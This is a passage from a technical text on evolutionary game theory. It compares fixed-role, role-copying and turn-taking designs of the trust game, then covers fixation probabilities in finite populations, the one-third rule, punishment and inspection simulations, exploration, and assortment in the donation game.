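The logarithm of z/y changes at the rate (R₂ − R₁)v, since P̄ cancels. This rate is positive as long as there are any investors, so the ratio of untrustworthy to trustworthy trustees keeps rising. Investors can spread for a while, but their payoff falls as the ratio rises. Once s falls below 1/R₁ they lose money, whereas a trustee never earns less than 0. Investors then become trustees by copying them. The ratio can stop rising only when v reaches zero, so the investors die out.

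The table follows the example over time:

| Time | Investors | Trustworthy trustees | Untrustworthy trustees | Investor's payoff | Trustworthy trustee's payoff | Untrustworthy trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 36.5% | 49.5% | 14% | 3.68 | 3.45 | 4.60 |
| 2.4 | 26% | 37% | 37% | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| 4.1 | 14% | 26% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
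| 6.7 | 6% | 19% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 1% | 14% | 85% | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| end | 0% | 13% | 87% | no investors | 0 | 0 |

Trustees copy investors at first, and the investors' share more than triples. It peaks at time 1, when 78 per cent of trustees are still trustworthy and an investor earns 3.68. The share then falls because trustees earn slightly more on average. If investors could copy only other investors and had the option of not investing, investing would keep spreading until the proportion of trustworthy trustees fell to one sixth.

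### Which end states are stable

As in the fixed-role game, the states without investors form a line of rest points, from all trustworthy to all untrustworthy. If a few players become investors, they earn R₁s − 1, while trustees still earn almost nothing because v is close to zero. A state on the line is therefore stable only if the trustworthy share s is below 1/R₁, which is 16.7 per cent when R₁ = 6.

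Only the part of the line below 1/R₁ is stable, although Towers and colleagues describe the whole line as stable. If 1 per cent of players become investors in a population split evenly between trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees, the investors earn about 2 each. Their share climbs to about 15 per cent before it collapses, and the trustworthy share ends at 13 per cent.

The last example ends at the same 13 per cent as the table above, though it starts from a very different state. Abbass and colleagues saw this kind of convergence in their plots for R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 8 and concluded that the steady state is independent of the initial distribution of players. They say the final mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees does depend on R₁ and R₂.

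The equations can be solved to check this. The trustworthy proportion s falls at the rate (R₂ − R₁)v s(1 − s), and v grows at a rate equal to an investor's payoff minus the average trustee's. Dividing one equation by the other gives v as a function of s. For R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 8 the solution is

v = (23s − 3)/24 + K s⁴/(1 − s)³

where the starting state determines the constant K. Between s = 0.5 and s = 0.13, the factor s⁴/(1 − s)³ shrinks more than a thousandfold. Unless K is large, the last term soon stops mattering and the population follows the straight line v = (23s − 3)/24, which reaches v = 0 at s = 3/23, or 13 per cent. For other multipliers, the line ends at 1/(1 + R₂ − R₂/R₁).

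K is large when trustworthy trustees are scarce at the start and investors plentiful, and the end state then depends on the start after all:

| Investors at start | Trustworthy at start | Untrustworthy at start | Trustworthy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 13.0% |
| one third | one third | one third | 13.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 79% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 5.4% |
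| 80% | 2% | 18% | 4.0% |

Investors die out from any starting mix that includes some untrustworthy trustees. The final share of trustworthy trustees can be any value on the stable part of the line. There seems to be a single end state when the starting mix has at least as many trustworthy trustees as untrustworthy ones.

The multipliers have a larger effect. Abbass and colleagues found that lower multipliers leave more trustworthy players at the end, because investors die out before untrustworthy trustees spread as far. With R₁ = 1.5 and R₂ = 2.9, the start in the first row leads to 52 per cent trustworthy trustees instead of 13 per cent.

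### The exception: no untrustworthy players at the start

If nobody is untrustworthy at the start, nobody can copy an untrustworthy player, and s stays at 1. Investors then earn R₁ − 1 and trustees R₁v. These payoffs are equal when investors make up (R₁ − 1)/(2R₁ − 1) of the population. For R₁ = 6, this is 5/11, so the population settles at about 45 per cent investors and 55 per cent trustworthy trustees, all earning 5. With more investors than that, trustees earn more and investors copy them. With fewer, the reverse happens.

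The population stays at this rest point only while it contains no untrustworthy players. The first untrustworthy player would earn 8 × 5/6 ≈ 6.67 while everyone else earned 5, and others would copy that player. The straight line in the solution above starts at this rest point, so the population would move along it until 13 per cent of trustees were trustworthy and there were no investors.

The exception is not a particularly good outcome either. Abbass and colleagues prove that the total payoff is highest when one player is a trustworthy trustee and everybody else invests. In a large population, the average payoff then approaches 2R₁ − 1 = 11, more than twice what copying achieves. The lone trustee would earn a very large payoff, so investors would copy it and the total would fall. Towers and colleagues trace this to an odd feature of the game, in which one trustee can turn any amount of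 investment into a return and any further trustees only divide the same proceeds.

### Arguments over treating a role as a strategy

Abbass and colleagues justify letting players choose their roles by arguing that people make this choice before they deal with each other. They call this a "social choice", as when one person chooses to invest and another to become a financial planner. Whether the planner is honest is a "behavioural choice", which they conjecture is a core attribute that depends on the person's values. Some people do choose an occupation based on what others earn in it. But the model lets a trustee adopt dishonesty as readily as an investor adopts a new occupation, which is hard to reconcile with honesty being a core attribute.

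Lim and Masuda raise two objections in *To Trust or Not to Trust*. The first is that investors cannot decline to invest. Only the trustees' behaviour decides whether an investor gains or loses, so Lim and Masuda suggest calling the model a "trustworthiness game". They compare it to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, which can discourage the first from offering too little. A model without refusals cannot be used to study when people start or stop trusting.

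The second objection is that the game ends because one of its roles has no players left. Abbass and colleagues describe investors as citizens and trustees as those who govern them. Under role-independent imitation, everybody ends up governing and no citizens remain. Lim and Masuda find this unrealistic, and it also conflicts with trust experiments, which always have players in both roles. They know of no earlier work that used this kind of copying for such games.

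The connection between the two objections becomes clear if the payoffs of the three-strategy game stay the same but players copy only within their own role. All investors do the same thing, so they have nothing to copy from one another, and their share stays at 10 per cent in the example. The trustworthy proportion of trustees falls from 89 per cent to 1 per cent in about 30 time units, and from then on every investor loses nearly 1 in every game. In the original model, an investor who keeps losing can stop investing only by becoming a trustee. The extinction of investors therefore stands in for the decision not to invest, which the model leaves out.

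Wang and colleagues criticize both designs, asking why a trustee should be able to change social position merely because investors earn more. They note that in a hierarchical society some people are always in the investor's position and others mostly in the trustee's. A citizen may well envy an official's income but be unable to take the official's job. Even where people can change occupation, they probably do so less often than they change how they treat a client, but the equations above use the same speed for both.

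Many later studies have nonetheless built on the original design. *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics* (Chica, Chiong and colleagues, 2017), which Abbass co-wrote, kept the three strategies and let players on networks copy one another regardless of role. In these games, the copying rule affected how much trust survived.

### Taking turns as investor and trustee

Lim and Masuda describe two standard ways to model games with two roles, which are to fix each player's role or to have each player take both. *Asymmetric games* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2012) discusses the replicator equation for both cases. The second approach turns the game into a larger one with a single role. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) explains that, in this approach, chance assigns the roles before each game, each with probability 1/2, and a strategy specifies what the player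 would do in each role.

In the trust game this gives four strategies: invest and be trustworthy, invest and be untrustworthy, don't invest but be trustworthy, and don't invest and be untrustworthy. A player's payoff is the average over the two roles. Players may copy anyone, and they copy both halves of a strategy at once. Lim and Masuda's example is a bank that lends to some banks and borrows from others. Their paper *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* extends the design to groups, using the example of firms that join a buying consortium in one deal and a selling alliance in another.

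For two players, let i be the share of players who invest when they are investors, and q the share who are trustworthy when they are trustees. With the payoffs of the binary trust game, the two halves of a player's payoff are

as an investor: ½[(1 + r)q − 1] if the player invests, 0 if not

as a trustee: ½ri if trustworthy, ½i if untrustworthy

Being untrustworthy as a trustee earns a player ½(1 − r)i more, whether or not that player invests in the other role. So as long as anyone invests, the ratio of untrustworthy to trustworthy players rises, both among those who invest and among those who don't. Trustworthiness declines until investing earns less than not investing, and then investing dies out.

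The end states again form a line on which nobody invests, and the stable part is where q is below 1/(1 + r). Lim and Masuda express the same condition as an untrustworthy share above r/(1 + r). For r = 0.8, the value in their plots, an end state is stable only if more than 44 per cent of players are untrustworthy. They prove that when players use the Fermi rule, all four strategies cannot coexist at a rest point. This result holds for groups of any size and for payoffs with synergy or discounting.

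### When taking turns matches fixed roles

The two designs can also follow the same path to the end state. Suppose that players who invest and players who don't are equally likely to be trustworthy at the start. Under the replicator equation they stay equally likely, because being untrustworthy adds the same amount to the payoff in both groups. The shares i and q then follow the fixed-role equations, with every rate halved. With r = 0.6, a population that starts with half the players investing and 90 per cent trustworthy follows the path of the fixed-role example but takes twice as long.

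The designs can give different results when the two halves of a strategy are correlated at the start. Suppose that 50 per cent of players invest and are trustworthy, 40 per cent don't invest but are trustworthy, and 10 per cent neither invest nor are trustworthy. The shares who invest and who are trustworthy are the same as before, but nobody invests and cheats, and copying cannot produce such players because a player who copies takes over a whole strategy. In this population the three strategies earn 0.37, 0.15 and 0.25 respectively. The players who invest and are trustworthy do best, and their strategy takes over completely, so the population reaches full trust.

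If no player both invests and cheats, the untrustworthy share falls whenever q is above 1/(2r), which is 83 per cent for r = 0.6. Players who invest and reciprocate earn income in both roles, which can outweigh what an untrustworthy non-investor gains by cheating. With fixed roles, the same starting shares lead to collapse, because an untrustworthy trustee has no investor income to lose.

Full trust is fragile here too, because each player earns 0.6 when everybody invests and is trustworthy, while a newcomer who invests and cheats earns 0.8. Even a tiny initial share of such newcomers eventually causes investing to fall.

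Wang and colleagues accept that one person may be both an investor and a trustee, but see no reason why that person's two strategies should change together. Someone may well copy a successful trader's way of buying and keep their own way of selling. If players copied the strategy for each role separately, from whoever did best in that role, the model would return to the fixed-role equations.

### The three designs compared

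| | Fixed roles | Copying across roles | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | two for each role | investor, trustworthy trustee, untrustworthy trustee | four, each covering both roles |
| Who copies whom | players copy others in their own role | players copy anyone and take on that player's role | players copy anyone and take on both halves of the strategy |
| What dies out | investing: the investors remain but keep their money | investors: everyone becomes a trustee | investing: everyone still has turns as investor but keeps their money |
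| The end state is stable if | fewer than 1/(1 + r) of trustees are trustworthy | fewer than 1/R₁ of players are trustworthy | fewer than 1/(1 + r) of players are trustworthy |
| Situations it fits | buyers and sellers, or citizens and officials, who seldom change places | people who choose an occupation by what it earns | banks that lend and borrow, firms that buy and sell, experiments in which participants play both roles |

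The three stability conditions are the same condition in different symbols. An investor who stakes 1 with a trustworthy trustee gets back R₁ in one game and 1 + r in the others, and in each game the end state is stable when the first person to invest would lose money. This condition depends on the payoffs and on random meetings, not on who copies whom. But who copies whom does affect what "extinction" means. A paper that reports the extinction of investors may be describing a population in which people still play the investor role but none of them invests, or one in which nobody plays that role any more. The two cases call for different remedies. Rewards for investing, for example, would reach nobody in the second case unless someone first became an investor again.

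### Telling payoffs from copying

With the same payoffs, letting players copy only within their own role, as above, stops investors from dying out in the three-strategy game, so their extinction comes from copying across roles. Towers and colleagues removed copying from the same game altogether. Their players choose each strategy with a probability that rises with its payoff, and they sometimes choose badly. With R₁ = 6, R₂ = 8 and a noise level of 1, the population settles at about 21 per cent investors, 29 per cent trustworthy trustees and 50 per cent untrustworthy ones. Investors earn the least, 1.23 against 1.58 for trustworthy trustees and 2.10 for untrustworthy ones, but they survive because a fixed fraction of players keeps choosing to invest.

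Modellers can also check whether a player at each rest point would gain by switching to a strategy that nobody uses. If so, the state is not a Nash equilibrium, and the population stays there only because players copy strategies already in use. The mixture of 45 per cent investors and 55 per cent trustworthy trustees fails this check, and so does full trust when players take turns. A state without investors passes it if fewer than 1/R₁ of the players are trustworthy.

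Finally, the modeller can add the same amount to the payoff of everyone in one role. This has no effect when roles are fixed or when players take turns, since players who take turns all receive the amount equally often. When players copy across roles, it can reverse the result. If every investor in the three-strategy game receives an allowance of 1.5, whatever the trustees do, all trustees still end up untrustworthy, but an investor now earns 0.5 even then. Instead of dying out, investors settle at about 6 per cent of the population. Whether investors survive in this design therefore depends on how the modeller measures an investor's income against a trustee's, a comparison that the other two designs don't require.

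## Small populations, chance and new strategies

The equations so far assume an infinitely large population in which nobody experiments. In a finite population, a strategy with a low payoff can take over by chance, and one person who experiments can bring back a strategy that had died out.

### A random walk between two ends

Let j be the number of cooperators in a population of N players. At most one player switches at each step, so j rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) models the donation game this way, as a chain of N + 1 states. The states j = 0 and j = N are absorbing, meaning that the population cannot leave them, because there is no other strategy to copy. Every population that only copies eventually reaches one of these two states. The modeller therefore has to find out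 how likely each one is and how long the population takes to reach it.

For j to rise, the focal player must be a defector, the model player must be a cooperator, and the focal player must copy. For j to fall, the roles are reversed. Both pairings are equally likely, so the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the copying. Under the Fermi rule, with P_C and P_D for the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, it is

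γⱼ = (probability that j falls)/(probability that j rises) = exp(β(P_D − P_C))

Let φⱼ be the probability that cooperators take over when there are j of them now. Then φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1. Traulsen and Hauert derive φ₁, the fixation probability of a single cooperator, in three steps:

1. The value φⱼ must equal the average of its possible values after the next step, which rearranges to φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ (φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁). Each extra cooperator thus adds γⱼ times as much to the chance of taking over as the one before.
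2. The first increment is φ₁ itself, so the next ones are γ₁φ₁, γ₁γ₂φ₁ and so on.
3. All N increments add up to φ_N − φ₀ = 1.

Dividing by the sum gives

φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1})

If payoffs have no effect on copying, every γ is 1 and φ₁ = 1/N, the benchmark for a strategy that spreads by chance alone.

### One cooperator among defectors

Suppose that everyone in a donation game plays against all N − 1 others and compares average payoffs. A defector meets all j cooperators and earns bj/(N − 1). A cooperator meets only the j − 1 others, and earns b(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c. The defector's lead is therefore

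P_D − P_C = c + b/(N − 1)

The second term arises because a cooperator does not help itself, so it has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. The replicator equation omits this term because it vanishes in a large population. With b = 3, it adds 0.06 to defectors' lead in a population of 50 and 0.33 in a population of 10. With only two players, the lead is b + c, because the whole benefit goes to the player the cooperator is compared with.

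The lead does not depend on j, so γ is the same in every state and the sum is a geometric series:

φ₁ = (γ − 1)/(γ^N − 1)

With b = 3, c = 1, β = 0.1 and N = 50, γ = exp(0.1061) ≈ 1.112 and γ⁵⁰ ≈ 202. The fixation probability is 0.112/201, or about 0.06 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a strategy with no payoff effect. With N = 10, γ ≈ 1.143 and γ¹⁰ ≈ 3.79, so the fixation probability is about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a strategy with no payoff effect. Without the extra term, the probability for N = 10 would be about 6 per cent.

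| Population | No payoff effect | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.4% | 5.1% | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.06% | practically 0 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.15% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Cooperators are always less likely to take over than a strategy with no effect on payoffs, but the gap is small when β times N is small. If half the players cooperate at the start and β = 0.1, cooperators take over in 34 per cent of populations of 10 and 7 per cent of populations of 50. In a population of 1,000 the chance is below one in 10²¹, so cooperators are almost certain to die out, as the replicator equation predicts.

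Chance can also eliminate defectors. A single defector among 49 cooperators has only about a 10 per cent chance of taking over at β = 0.1, although defection strictly dominates cooperation. In the remaining cases, the defector and any players who imitated it switch to cooperation before defection becomes common.

Values of β from different papers are not always comparable. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco add up the payoffs from all N − 1 games instead of averaging them, which multiplies every payoff difference by N − 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 and a population of 20, they find that cooperators have a reasonable chance only when β is as low as 0.01. This is equivalent to β = 0.19 when payoffs are averaged. At that value, a single cooperator takes over with a probability of about 0.4 per cent, compared with a benchmark of 5 per cent.

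### The one-third rule

In a game with a threshold, the replicator equation predicts that a single newcomer's strategy dies out. In a finite population, the strategy may get past the threshold by luck. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) states the one-third rule for coordination games with weak selection. If the threshold is below one third, the newcomer's strategy takes over a population of size N with probability above 1/N, which is the probability for a strategy with no effect on payoffs.

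For example, suppose that hunting hare always pays 1, and hunting stag pays a fixed amount if the partner does the same and otherwise nothing. In a population of 100 with β = 0.01, the fixation probabilities are as follows, against a benchmark of 1 per cent:

| Payoff from a shared stag | Threshold | One stag hunter among hare hunters | One hare hunter among stag hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.26% | 0.29% |
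| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.91% | 0.72% |

In the second row, stag hunting is risk dominant because its threshold is below one half, and a newcomer who hunts stag takes over more often than one who hunts hare. But the threshold is above one third, so both take over less often than a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on payoffs.

The number one third comes from the sum in the formula for φ₁. The ratio γ₁ appears in all N − 1 products, γ₂ in all but one, and so on, so the payoff difference in state j counts N − j times. States with few newcomers count most because every successful invasion has to pass through them and most attempts fail there. With these weights, the average share of newcomers is one third. In a two-player game the payoff difference is linear in the share, so its weighted average equals its value at one third, which is positive if the threshold is below one third.

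With larger groups the payoff difference is usually curved, and *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that the condition is no longer tied to the rest point. Instead, the gains from switching, d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, are weighted by G, G − 1, G − 2 and so on, and their weighted sum must be positive. In the four-player public good that needs two contributors and is worth 3, the gains are −1, 2, −1 and −1. The threshold is only 0.16, but the weighted sum is −4 + 6 − 2 − 1 = −1, so a single contributor does worse than the benchmark. This is partly because contributing stops paying again once 55 per cent contribute.

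The one-third rule also requires selection to be weak relative to the size of the population, so *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* assumes that the product of selection intensity and population size goes to zero. With a shared stag worth 5 and a threshold of 0.2, a stag hunter in a population of 1,000 with β = 0.1 takes over about 4 times in 10 million, far below the benchmark of 1 in 1,000. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) shows that the fixation probability depends on which limit a modeller takes first. Applying the rule to a large population therefore requires a very small β.

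### Why stable mixtures come to an end

The snowdrift game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 has a stable mixture of one third cooperators under the replicator equation. In a finite population, chance keeps moving the share around that value, and sooner or later a run of bad luck carries it to an absorbing end. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size and with selection intensity. For this game under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the averages are:

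| Population | Average time until one strategy is lost, in revisions per player |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 60 |
| 50 | about 4,000 |
| 100 | about 10 million |

A mixture is therefore permanent for practical purposes in a population of 100 but not in one of 20. The equation's stable rest point still describes the population for most of the time before the mixture is lost.

The rest point also affects which strategy survives. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco study a snowdrift game with 20 players in which the rest point is at 9 cooperators. Any starting share of cooperators between 25 and 75 per cent gives about the same result, because the population first moves to the rest point. Cooperators then take over in about 15 per cent of cases at β = 0.05 and 2 per cent at β = 0.1, again with payoffs added up. Defectors win more often because the rest point is slightly closer to a population of all defectors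 than to one of all cooperators, and stronger selection magnifies this advantage.

### Crime and inspection

In the inspection game, the penalty has no effect on the average crime rate over a cycle of the replicator equations. In finite populations, such cycles do not last. In 2005 simulations of the courtship game, Traulsen and colleagues found that under the local update the swings widen on average in any finite population, by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the population size, until a strategy dies out.

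Ishikawa and Fontanari use this to ask whether penalties matter after all. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each combination of payoffs. At the start, half the citizens committed crimes and half the inspectors inspected. Inspecting lowered an inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a criminal raised it by 4. For a fixed gain from crime, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

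Very high and light penalties eliminate crime for different reasons. With a very high penalty, a criminal who is caught almost always switches, while inspectors respond slowly because the copying rule divides their small payoff differences by the same large Δ. Crime disappears before the inspectors react. With a light penalty, the cycle passes close to the state where every inspector inspects. The last inspector who doesn't inspect switches by chance, and crime slowly dies out because it now has a lower payoff than obeying the law.

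When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the initial share of criminals, not on the penalty. If fewer than 25 per cent of citizens are criminals at the start, inspectors do better by not inspecting, so they all quickly stop and crime takes over. If more than 25 per cent are, all inspectors start to inspect and crime dies out.

These results show that chance can make an otherwise irrelevant payoff matter, but they are weak as policy advice for two reasons. First, the effect of a very high penalty depends on the shared Δ, which lets a penalty on citizens slow down the inspectors' learning. Second, a single person who experiments would upset any of the four possible end states. For instance, if all citizens obey the law and all inspectors inspect, an inspector who stops saves the cost of 1, and others will copy that.

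### Institutional punishment

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) studies a public goods game in groups of 50 with three strategies. Defectors contribute nothing, and cooperators contribute 1 to the common pool. Punishers also contribute 1 and pay for an institution that fines everyone who doesn't support it. The institution works only in groups with at least 10 punishers. In the case where chance matters most, it fines defectors 3 and cooperators only 0.15, while a punisher's cost is at most 1.5 and falls when many share it.

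Under the replicator equation, this population ends up with only defectors. While punishers are common, the fines drive defectors down. But cooperators earn slightly more than punishers and replace them. The institution then collapses, and the few remaining defectors take over.

A finite population may have no defectors left by then. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated populations of six sizes, from 100 to 20,000 players, who used proportional imitation based on single results. They ran each setting 10,000 times, with half the players punishers at the start. Punishers never took over, but cooperators very often did in the small populations, and also in the large ones if few players cooperated at the start. Cooperators are almost certain to win if their initial share is below a threshold that falls only slowly with population size, from about 10 per cent in a population of 100 to 4.5 per cent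 in one of 20,000.

Cooperators do better when fewer of them are present at the start. When nearly everyone is a punisher, a cooperator earns 0.15 more than a punisher and a defector earns 1.7 less, so defectors decline more than ten times as fast as cooperators increase. A smaller group of cooperators takes longer to replace the punishers, which makes it more likely that the last defector switches strategy before the institution collapses. Ishikawa and Fontanari note that this is not a robust way to maintain cooperation, since one defector can invade a population of cooperators of any size.

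### Adding exploration

People sometimes try things that nobody around them does. The replicator-mutator equation adds this exploration, which biologists call mutation. In the simplest version, players leave strategy j for strategy i at a fixed rate qⱼᵢ without copying anyone:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄) + Σⱼ (xⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ qᵢⱼ)

With two strategies and the same rate μ in both directions, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂) + μ(1 − 2x)

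In the donation game, P₁ − P₂ = −c. A population without cooperators is no longer at rest, because explorers keep arriving at the rate μ. The share of cooperators settles where copying removes them as fast as exploration adds them:

x = [c + 2μ − √(c² + 4μ²)]/(2c)

| Exploration rate μ (with c = 1) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' share in the long run | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 29% |

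For a small exploration rate μ, the share of cooperators is roughly μ/c, and it stays below a half however large μ is. Under proportional imitation with b = 3 (so Δ = 4), an exploration rate of 0.01 leaves 3.8 per cent cooperators instead of 1 per cent. A positive share of cooperators in such a model is therefore no evidence that cooperators earn more than defectors. Experiments are needed to measure how often people explore.

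Another version of the equation, common in biology, treats exploration as errors in copying:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ Pⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ P̄

Here qⱼᵢ is the probability that someone who copies strategy j ends up with strategy i. Errors happen only when somebody is copied, and players are copied in proportion to their payoffs, so the result depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. According to the results of Balabanova and colleagues for the linear public goods game, with four players and r = 2, cooperators still die out if fewer than 25 per cent of copies go wrong, because a population of defectors earns 0 and so produces no errors. Adding 1 to every payoff, which doesn't change the replicator equation, would keep some cooperators in the population. For people, whose payoffs have no natural zero, the first version is usually safer.

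The effect of exploration depends on population size. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, show for the Moran process that, when payoffs have no effect, two strategies mix if the exploration rate is above 1/(N + 2). Below that rate, everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. They then add payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1 and c = 0.25, with a selection intensity of 0.2 and an exploration rate of 1 per cent. In a population of 10,000, the cooperators' share stays close to 14 per cent, as the equation predicts. In a population of 50, where the critical rate is about 2 per cent, the most common state has no cooperators, and the distribution has a second, lower peak where everyone cooperates.

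### When exploration is rare

If players explore so rarely that each newcomer takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, the population is nearly always uniform. The modeller can then treat the process as jumps between uniform states. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) does this under the Fermi rule. The probability of each jump comes from the fixation probability of a single newcomer, and these probabilities determine how much of the time the population spends in each uniform state.

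In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, β = 0.1 and 50 players, about one in 1,800 cooperators who appear among defectors takes over the population, compared with about one in 10 defectors who appear among cooperators. Everyone therefore cooperates roughly 0.5 per cent of the time, which is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. With 10 players the probabilities are 5.1 and 17 per cent, and everyone cooperates 23 per cent of the time. In both cases the average share of cooperators is above zero, although no population stays mixed for long.

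The method fails if the game has a stable mixture. In the snowdrift game above with 100 players, a new strategy can coexist with the old one for 10 million revisions per player. The method would work only if exploration were rarer than that, and even then it would leave out most of what happens between uniform states.

### Payoffs that vary for everyone at once

Chance can also enter through the payoffs. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, model shocks that hit a whole population together, such as a bad harvest or a fall in the stock market. In each round, one random number with an average of zero raises or lowers all payoffs, each in proportion to its normal size. A player then copies a model whose chance of being chosen rises with payoff. For weak selection of strength s, the share of cooperators follows

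dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[P_C − P_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

where σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shocks affect each strategy's payoff. The added term is positive when cooperators are in the minority, so unequal shocks help whichever strategy is rarer.

In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while a defector gets 8 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. When s = 0.1 and the shocks have a standard deviation four times the normal payoffs, the equation gives a stable mixture with 25 per cent cooperators, which the population reaches if more than about 8 per cent cooperate at the start. When the standard deviation is five times the payoffs, all-defection is no longer stable, and the population moves to 38 per cent cooperators from any starting mix of the two strategies. Simulations of 10,000 players show the same change as the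 shocks grow: at first only defection occurs, then either defection or coexistence, and then only coexistence.

These shocks are very large, although stronger selection would reduce the size needed. The effect also depends on the copying rule. Wang, Su and colleagues find that shared shocks make no difference if players compare payoffs in pairs, as under the Fermi rule. The response to being ahead then mirrors the response to being behind, so good and bad shocks cancel. This kind of payoff noise therefore doesn't save cooperators in the models of human copying used in most of the earlier examples.

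### Checking a simulation

Cooperators may survive in a simulation because of the population size, noise or the stopping time. Several checks can distinguish these causes.

Repeating a run from the same starting shares shows how often each end state occurs. In one of their settings for institutional punishment, Ishikawa and Fontanari started four runs with 10,000 players almost exactly on the boundary between two outcomes. Two ended with only punishers, one with only cooperators and one with only defectors. An average over runs can obscure such differences. In 10-player donation games that start half cooperative with β = 0.1, the average share of cooperators settles at 34 per cent, but no population remains mixed, and about a third consist entirely of cooperators.

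The next check is to increase the population, say tenfold, while holding the starting shares and the payoff scale fixed. If players add up their payoffs, β has to fall in proportion, or selection will also become stronger. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* describes repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which finite populations keep cycling between cooperation and defection even though the equation settles at a rest point. Swings caused by chance, like these, shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size, so they should be about a tenth as wide in a population 100 times as large. Cycles that come from the equation itself would stay the same size.

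A simulation can mislead if it stops too early or runs too long. In a large population playing the donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.01, cooperators who start as half the population fall to 38 per cent after 100 revisions per player, which could be mistaken for survival, and to 0.7 per cent after 1,000. In the snowdrift game with 50 players and β = 1, a simulation of 1,000 revisions will usually show coexistence, and one of 20,000 will almost always show extinction. Plotting the share on a logarithmic scale against time helps with the first problem, because a steady decline in a small share then appears as a straight line instead of a curve that seems to flatten near zero.

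Finally, the modeller can switch exploration on or off. If cooperators survive only with exploration, halving the exploration rate should roughly halve their share. If they survive only without it, as in the punishment simulations, adding one defector after the population has become uniform is enough to test the result.

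## When players meet and copy neighbours or their own kind

In a well-mixed population, people play with anyone and copy anyone. Together, these assumptions make cooperation collapse in the donation game and investment collapse in the trust game. Relaxing them one at a time shows how much each contributes.

### Meeting one's own kind

Assortment means that players meet their own kind more often than chance would bring about. Suppose that a player in the donation game meets someone of the same type with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Players still copy anyone. If x is the cooperators' share, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − a)x. The expected payoffs are

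P₁ = b[a + (1 − a)x] − c for cooperators

P₂ = b(1 − a)x for defectors

and the difference is

g(x) = ab − c

In the well-mixed game, the benefit b dropped out of this difference. With assortment, cooperators receive the benefit more often than defectors do, so b remains, multiplied by a. Cooperators spread if ab is greater than c and die out if it is smaller. For b = 3 and c = 1, the dividing line is a = 1/3. When 10 per cent of the population cooperate, the payoffs on either side of it are these:

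| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | 46% | 28% |
| Defector's chance of meeting a cooperator | 6% | 8% |
| Cooperator's expected payoff | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| Defector's expected payoff | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Cooperator's lead | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is the same whatever the share of cooperators. Under the replicator equation, cooperators therefore rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in about 22 time units when a = 0.4, and fall from 90 to 10 per cent in about 11 when a = 0.2.

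The condition is a form of Hamilton's rule, rb > c, which biologists use to explain help among relatives. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines r as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, which here equals a. Interacting with relatives raises r, but *Evolution of Cooperation* points out that any other cause of assortment does the same.

There is a single threshold for a because every cooperator adds the same benefit b, whoever receives it. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, rare cooperators spread if a is above 1/3, but a population of cooperators can keep out defectors only if a is above 1/2. Between these values the two strategies coexist, and with a = 0.4, a third of the population cooperates.

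### How copying creates clusters

The formula takes a as given. A network can produce assortment without anyone choosing partners. This idea goes back to a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which players on a grid interact only with their neighbours. Suppose each player has k neighbours and plays the donation game with all of them.

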